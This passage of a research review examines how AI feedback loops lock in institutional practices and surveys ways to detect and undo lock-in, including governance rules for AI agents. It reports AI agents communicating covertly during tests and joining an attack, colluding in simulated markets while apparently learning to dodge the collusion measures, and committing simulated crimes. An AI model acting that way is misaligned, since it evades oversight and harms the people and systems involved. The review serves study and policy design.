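Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending, starting from American credit scores. Retraining on accepted applicants alone ended further from the right model than their own method, which assumes the worst plausible case about people the lender refused. Adding records from earlier rounds hardly helped. Their method requires an estimate of how quickly the chance of repayment changes between similar applicants, which lenders can't get from accepted applicants alone. In one test they got it by accepting a small number of applicants at random as a holdout, though a lender doing this will lose money when some of them default.

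### Tracing the data

An institution can also keep a record of how far earlier models shaped its training data. For each item, it would note whether a model produced it, whether a person who produced it had seen a model's suggestion first, and which version made the suggestion. The police in the patrol example needed a record like this to correct for their extra patrols. A language model developer could use it to estimate what share of each new batch is independent human writing. In Hardt's analysis of retraining, that share determines how quickly errors fade.

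The record shows exposure to earlier models but not their influence, which it would tend to understate. A pupil who never used the grader may have learned the layout from a teacher who did, and text from the open web usually has no history attached. Comparing two trial versions, as the exam contractor did, measures the influence more directly but costs more.

### Switching the system off

To test for hysteresis, researchers can switch a system on and then off for the same people and compare them with a group that never has it. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial switched its system on and then off for the same people, but the X experiment did not.

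The exam board could return 100 ordinary schools to human marking and keep tracking the 100 that never had the grader. If use of the layout stayed near 80% in the first group and 50% in the second, the effect would have outlasted its cause. But a single measurement could mislead the board. If the gap between the groups halved every three years, 69% of pupils in the first group would still use the layout after two years, which might look like hysteresis. Only later measurements, such as 65% after three years and 57.5% after six, would show that the effect was fading.

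A trial in a few schools also can't show what would happen if the whole country stopped using the layout. The trial might exaggerate how hard it is to leave, because textbooks and inspectors would still favour the layout. It might also make leaving look too easy, because a few schools can borrow experienced examiners that a whole country wouldn't have.

An institution can test for that last problem with a drill, in which it works without the AI system for a few days and records how much work gets done, how many mistakes people make and who makes them. Suppose the board still has 150 examiners, and in a drill each marks 20 scripts a day to a good standard. They would need 67 working days to mark all 200,000 scripts. If universities need the results in 30, the board depends on the AI grader even though its examiners mark well.

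Staff can prepare for a drill they know about, so surprise drills are more informative, though in a hospital they may be too dangerous. A drill's success may depend on staff who learned the work before the AI system arrived, so an institution should report newer staff's results separately. Drills can reveal that a practice is locked in, but they can't detect a locked-in objective.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

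Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs that a system is close to a tipping point. The best-known sign is *critical slowing down*, in which the system recovers more slowly from small shocks. In a loop with gain *g*, each round multiplies what remains of a shock by *g*, so shocks fade slowly when *g* is close to 1. New shocks then add to what remains of earlier ones, which makes ordinary fluctuations larger.

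| Loop gain | Rounds until half of a shock has faded | Variance of fluctuations, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 times |

Park and colleagues' model of skill and delegation has this property. When people have full skill and delegate almost nothing, a temporary rise in delegation fades at a rate proportional to 1 − K, where K is the AI system's capability. Recovery therefore takes ten times as long at K = 0.95 as at K = 0.5. A hospital could look for slow recovery after an unusual event, such as a staff shortage that made doctors rely on AI for a month.

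False alarms are a serious problem. Fluctuations can grow because the outside world has become more turbulent, and recovery can slow because of budget cuts, even when no tipping point is near. Suppose 50 of 1,000 institutions are near a tipping point, and a test catches 40 of them but also flags a fifth of the other 950. Of its 230 alarms, 190 would be false. The test can also miss real cases, because a large shock or a sudden jump in AI capability can push an institution past the tipping point before recovery has slowed noticeably.

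In institutions that change slowly, slower recovery may show up too late to be useful. With a gain of 0.9 and a new grader every two years, a shock to the exam would take 13 years to fade by half. The signal also disappears after lock-in, because the new state is stable too. Once 95% of pupils use the layout, the exam recovers quickly from any small departure, so fast recovery could mean either that nothing is wrong or that the board is too late. Falling diversity, which Qiu and colleagues propose as a sign of locked-in beliefs, doesn't reset after lock-in. Slower recovery is probably best used to decide where to run a holdout or a drill.

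### Which states can the institution still reach?

*AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) treats the loss of oversight more formally. It starts with a list of forbidden states, such as an agency relying on a risk score more than its reviewers can check. A system counts as responsible only if no sequence of permitted steps leads to any of these states.

Basir represents an agency as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for things that build up or run down, and events add or remove tokens. In the paper's example, a public agency uses a risk score, and each step that follows is defensible on its own. Caseworkers defer to the score because it saves time, managers write it into the procedures, and the agency cuts its reviews because the score seems reliable. Later versions then learn from cases that the score influenced.

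Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency starts with five units of review staff and no reliance on the score. Each quiet year, it moves one unit of staff to other work and adds one unit of reliance. After three years it has two units of review staff and three of reliance, which is a forbidden state. A rule that review staff may never fall below three units makes this state unreachable, because the agency has to stop after the second year.

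The approach lets auditors track how many ordinary steps separate the agency from a forbidden state, as well as how accurate it is. But it contains no data, its proofs are only sketches, and its claim that a system will eventually enter any bad state it can reach is too strong. If the chance of getting there were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance would never exceed 2%. The guarantee also depends on the list of possible steps being complete. If the diagram left out a government cutting the review budget, auditors would certify an agency that was about to lose its reviewers.

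### Who is allowed to look?

Impact assessors are supposed to combine such evidence, decide whether the effects are harmful, and specify who should do what about them. Matias and Wright argue that standard tests for bias don't suit adaptive algorithms, which reflect people's behaviour and change with it. They suggest looking for patterns of feedback instead. In *herding*, for example, an algorithm steers people towards whatever is already popular, and in *suppressing*, it learns to hide opportunities from groups historically denied them. They admit that researchers can't yet reliably predict these patterns or say which remedies work. They also think governments lack the tests and staff to inspect the many adaptive algorithms in use.

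The European Union already requires something similar under its Digital Services Act. The largest online platforms and search engines must assess their risks to society every year and have outside auditors check their safeguards. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found the reports so long and legalistic that the publication it appeared in built an AI tool to search them. Platforms write their own assessments, so outsiders need data to check them.

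The data for a whole loop are usually split among several organizations. In the exam example, the contractor has the training data, the board has the marks and the schools know what they taught. But a platform often has nearly all the data for its loop, including results from A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users. Some of the holdouts researchers want may therefore already exist.

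*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two legal ways for researchers to get platform data to study these risks. They can ask a platform directly for public data. For other data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks, among other things, that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. ChatGPT has been on the list of services as a search engine since August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

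In practice, regulators had not yet approved a single application for non-public data, according to a 16 September talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Researchers have to apply separately for each platform and guess what data it holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial. Researchers had also asked for the platforms' A/B tests. These access rules apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, so they don't give researchers access to the records of lenders, hospitals or exam contractors.

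Better access would let a regulator use an indicator to decide whether a company may keep its system, but the company would then have a reason to improve the indicator by any means available. It could treat people differently if it knew they were in a holdout group, or hire temporary staff for a drill. The exam board could remove its measured bias just by giving its examiners the new guide.

An outside body could make this harder by choosing the holdout itself and keeping it secret. It could also seal a few hundred old scripts with their original marks, then mix some of them into each year's pile. If examiners started giving those scripts different marks, their standards would have moved, however closely they agreed with the grader. The scripts would have to be sealed before the board adopted the grader, while it still had examiners who had never seen the grader's marks.

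## How could lock-in be prevented or undone?

If the exam board's holdout shows that its grader overvalues the approved layout, the board could change the data the grader learns from or rebuild its ability to work without the grader. It could also ask parliament to limit what any exam board may hand over to AI. Most published proposals aim to prevent lock-in, and researchers know much less about how to end it.

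### Changing what the system learns from

Retraining alone doesn't help much because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, each new model shifts the data again.

A better approach gives less weight to data that earlier versions influenced. Suppose a loop has a gain of 1.2, and the feedback is proportional to the weight of influenced data in training. If a sixth of the weight goes to independent data, the gain falls to 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, and with a third it falls to 0.8. The exam contractor could use essays from the held-out schools, marked by examiners with the original guide, and count each one several times, although the grader would then copy more of those few examiners' quirks. The patrol simulations and Hardt's analysis of retraining support this approach, but only where someone knows which data are independent. The contractor could also discount the influenced essays too heavily. If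 pupils really had learned to argue better since the grader arrived, most of the evidence would be in those essays.

A system can also keep trying options it currently rates poorly, but short trials may not be enough. In Arthur's second example, the better technology, B, caught up with A's starting value only after 20 people had adopted it, so a company that tested B on five customers would drop it. Similarly, the exam board would learn little from rewarding the occasional unusual essay, since few pupils write one well without practice. It could instead let 50 schools teach and sit the exam without the layout for three years. Their pupils would bear the risk, so the board would have to make sure universities treated their marks fairly.

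Developers could also stop treating approval as an independent measure of what people want. The study that found angrier tweets in Twitter's engagement-based ranking also tested ranking tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

Edelman and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, because a record of choices leaves out people's reasons. Someone who puts work before family looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or under pressure. Economists have tried to exclude choices driven by influences such as addiction, but the choices themselves don't show which influences to exclude, so someone has to decide. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, structured descriptions of what people care about and why. An assistant with such a model might work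 out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. They concede that these models are still mostly theoretical. An AI system can also change people's reasons, just as it can change their ratings.

### Keeping the ability to leave

Fallback capacity is expensive. To mark every script in the 30 days available, the exam board would need 334 examiners instead of 150, and most of them would have little to do in a normal year. It could instead pay a reserve of teachers to mark some scripts each year without the grader, to stay in practice. Such spending looks wasteful until something goes wrong, so the law probably needs to require it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act partly does this for finance. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers that use outside computing services for critical work to prepare and test exit plans.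 But a bank's plan can be to move to another company's AI system, so the Act doesn't guarantee that the bank's staff could do the work.

An expiry date forces an AI system's supporters to argue for keeping it, instead of leaving critics to argue for its removal. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, France allowed AI to search camera footage of large events for dangers such as abandoned bags, but only until March 2025. The permission lapsed even though Parliament voted to extend the trial to 2027. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. The government then put the extension into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Expiry dates probably work less well for a system that an institution uses every day, because by the renewal date the institution may have nobody left who can do the work without it. A law could therefore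 require a drill before each renewal to show that staff can still do so.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted important decisions that software makes alone, and it usually lets people contest them and ask for human review. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. In the same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. But a review helps one person at a time. Robodebt continued after some people had won their cases, so reviews weaken a loop only if the reversals also change the rules or the training data.

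Institutions may also want to change supplier. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor. This makes switching cheaper, but the new supplier's system might have the same objective. If the exam board's new contractor trained its grader on the same essays and marks, the grader would probably reward the same layout.

### Rules for AI agents

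Groups of AI agents may need institutions of their own. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Törnberg argues that aligning each agent individually won't prevent such cases, and draws seven principles from research on human institutions. The table applies these principles to a scientific journal run by AI agents.

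| Principle | In the journal | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Agents' operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews, or operators who favour one another |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their posts only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Editors play safe, or established ones gather power |
| Separate functions | One process checks whether a paper is sound, another how much attention it deserves | The two processes may not coordinate |
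| Independent judgement | Reviewers use different models and write their reviews before seeing the others | Different models may share the same errors |
| Criticism and correction | Agents earn rewards for repeating studies and finding mistakes | Pointless or strategic challenges |
| Human direction | People set goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue what people can measure and miss unexpected discoveries |
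| Learning and adaptation | People compare different rules and revise them | Agents develop informal habits that get round the rules |

Törnberg presents these principles as ideas to test and runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal that applies five of them. Independent judgement and correction seem most useful against lock-in, because they preserve some reviewers' ability to notice when a shared standard has changed.

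There is some evidence that enforced rules change what AI agents do. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents run competing firms that chose how much of several products to make. The firms could collude by each specialising in different products. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules and 44% of 90 runs with a written ban. It fell to 5.6% when a program monitored the market, issued warnings and took between 35% and 100% of a round's profits from firms that broke the rules.

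The agents don't seem to have absorbed these rules, since 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. The program also penalised market concentration and specialisation, the same two things the researchers used to measure collusion, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid the signs of collusion. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests competition really increased, but the fines may explain some of that fall.

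In *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), blocking harmful acts worked better than punishing them. The agents lived in a simulated town where they could steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. When software checked each act before it took effect, it refused 341 crimes over 18 runs and none succeeded. Punishment had no visible effect on punished agents. In one study, the median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. One agent committed at least 86% of those crimes, largely because of its instructions, so the result may not apply to agents in general.

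The researchers also divided the agents among three organisations and put one organisation in charge of enforcement. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. A shared record that every organisation could check prevented both. However, two of the researchers designed the system behind this record, and the agents all ran on Grok and had no way to attack the record. Blocking also requires someone to list the forbidden acts in advance, so it would not have stopped the essay grader, which never did anything forbidden.

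Rules that work for one model may fail for its successor. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could spend resources to punish one another. Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking among AI agents, cites another experiment, in which reasoning models preferred an institution without enforcement and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined one that punished free-riders. It also notes that earlier studies hadn't tested whether agents go back to obeying rules after enforcement stops.

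*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies the idea inside a single AI system. The system's parts would compete for computing resources under rules that penalise parts for harmful behaviour. People would still choose the parts, set the rules and monitor the results. Chai hopes to make misalignment "costly, detectable, and correctable" but reports no experiment.

There is a good case for building institutions early. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, checked OpenClaw, an open network of AI agents, for 64 functions based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of society, and found at most 19% of them. Nobody has shown that agents need all 64. But Ruan also argues that rules are easier to introduce before habits settle, which fits Arthur's model, where an early subsidy was much cheaper than a late one.

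### Limits for whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, propose measuring people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, and then protecting it. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax AI earnings. They could also make democratic processes faster and give people AI delegates to represent their interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and countries that adopt strict limits may fall behind. The paper therefore also calls for research into how to align a whole civilisation, which nobody yet knows how to do.

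Edelman and colleagues call their version *full-stack alignment*, which means aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time. They would use thick models of value to keep users' wishes from getting lost as they pass through companies and markets. This could help companies that want to serve people but measure the wrong thing. A company that knew exactly what its users valued might still put revenue first, so the proposal also depends on changing what investors and regulators reward.

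To prevent cultural lock-in, *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minorities. The assemblies would set binding standards, including a minimum diversity for what AI systems produce or recommend. New kinds of cultural AI, such as companions, would need permission before release. These rules would protect cultural alternatives while they still exist, but they would delay useful products and require a way to measure diversity. They would also give public bodies a lot of power over culture, which Kulveit and colleagues warn could weaken democratic control of the state.

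*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) proposes barring AI systems from making decisions that are very hard to reverse, such as using weapons. AI systems also couldn't directly control critical resources, or expand their own powers faster than a slow fixed rate without outside approval. The paper points out that small risks add up. If each of a million decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is 63%.

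Shu and Wei offer a theorem that these limits would keep people in control even if AI systems sometimes made mistakes. It assumes that people always enforce the limits, but as the paper explains, institutions want to save time and wages, so human approval tends to become a formality. The proof also has a gap, because powers that grow at a steady rate, however slowly, eventually exceed any bound. The limits could also miss gradual lock-in, such as the spread of the essay layout through thousands of small decisions, each easy to reverse.

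Amodei's November proposal would slow the loop in which AI systems help build their successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main passage, under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. People would have more time to find faults in each model before it influenced the next, but the wait wouldn't correct any fault they missed.

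Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate a similar delay for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delay is short because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates use forecasting models from the same group, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

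Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this inadequate. With one wait per generation, the total would be 84 days over the six further generations of models that Häggström assumes.

A binding rule to delay internal deployment would need an outside check. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that companies file a digital fingerprint of each model version with an auditor and use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. Each version would be compared with the last one that completed the wait, so that companies couldn't avoid the wait through many small improvements. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example if a company needed a new model to stop a harmful one.

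Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. The waiting period looks much more useful if, as Amodei believes, the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause.

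### What should stay hard to change?

Measures that make a bad AI system easy to remove could also make a good rule easy to remove. A right to a fair trial gives little protection if a government can suspend it whenever voters are angry. Constitutions deal with this by making some rules harder to change than others. Germany's constitution even forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

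A society could protect its methods for finding mistakes and leave most policies open to change. The exam board could make the holdout, the sealed scripts and the right of appeal hard to abolish, but review the marking guide every few years. People also want to rule out some acts permanently, such as torture, so those bans would need protection too. Protected methods can still go wrong. For example, an appeals body might start to rely on the AI system whose decisions it reviews.

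Governments could also make options harder to remove than to restore. A ministry might need a two-thirds vote to dismiss the last human examiners but a simple majority to rehire them. The drawback is that such a rule could also let a minority delay good irreversible changes, as it could have done with the eradication of smallpox.

### Who decides that an objective is wrong?

The people who judge the exam may have learned their standards from the grader. Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem and wants assemblies to set standards before an AI system spreads. But members of later assemblies will have grown up with the systems that earlier assemblies approved.

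Großmann's advice implies judging the exam against its original purpose. This avoids the problem but assumes that the original purpose was right. Edelman and colleagues mention societies that came to reject slavery. That change would have counted as drift under a standard that predated it.

The board could also consult people with less exposure to the grader, such as examiners abroad. If they preferred other essays, the grader might have distorted local taste, or the two countries might simply have different traditions. The board could then tell parents how the layout spread, show them excellent essays in other styles, and ask them again some months later. If parents still preferred the layout, the case for calling it a mistake would be weaker. None of these checks is decisive, but if their results conflict, the board has a good reason to avoid steps it can't reverse.

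### Undoing lock-in that already exists

Most of these proposals preserve the ability to reverse course. An institution that has already lost its examiners, independent data and original standard would have to rebuild them, and there are few examples to learn from.

Sweden undid one kind of lock-in in 1967, when all its drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning, after the government had spent four years preparing. This worked because drivers already knew how to drive and only had to switch at the same time. An education ministry could similarly announce a date after which the essay layout would earn no extra marks, but it couldn't produce thousands of good examiners by then.

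An institution can recover a lost skill if people elsewhere have kept it. The US Navy stopped training officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, then brought the training back because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. Merchant officers had gone on learning the method, so there were still people who could teach it. This suggests that a hospital or exam board that has lost its own experts could recover their skills, as long as others in the profession still have them.

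The order of the steps probably matters. If the exam board switched off the grader first, its examiners would go on rewarding the layout, because they trained on the rewritten guide. The board would do better to restore the old guide, retrain examiners with the sealed scripts, and only then replace the grader. It would also have to continue until use of the layout fell below the 40% tipping point. If anyone with power profited from the layout, the board might also need to compensate or overrule them, as Britain did with the owners of its coal wagons.

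Nobody has tested such a sequence. Researchers could start by letting groups of AI agents settle into a harmful habit and comparing ways to end it. They would then need to check the results with people, who, unlike AI agents, can't be restarted without their memories.
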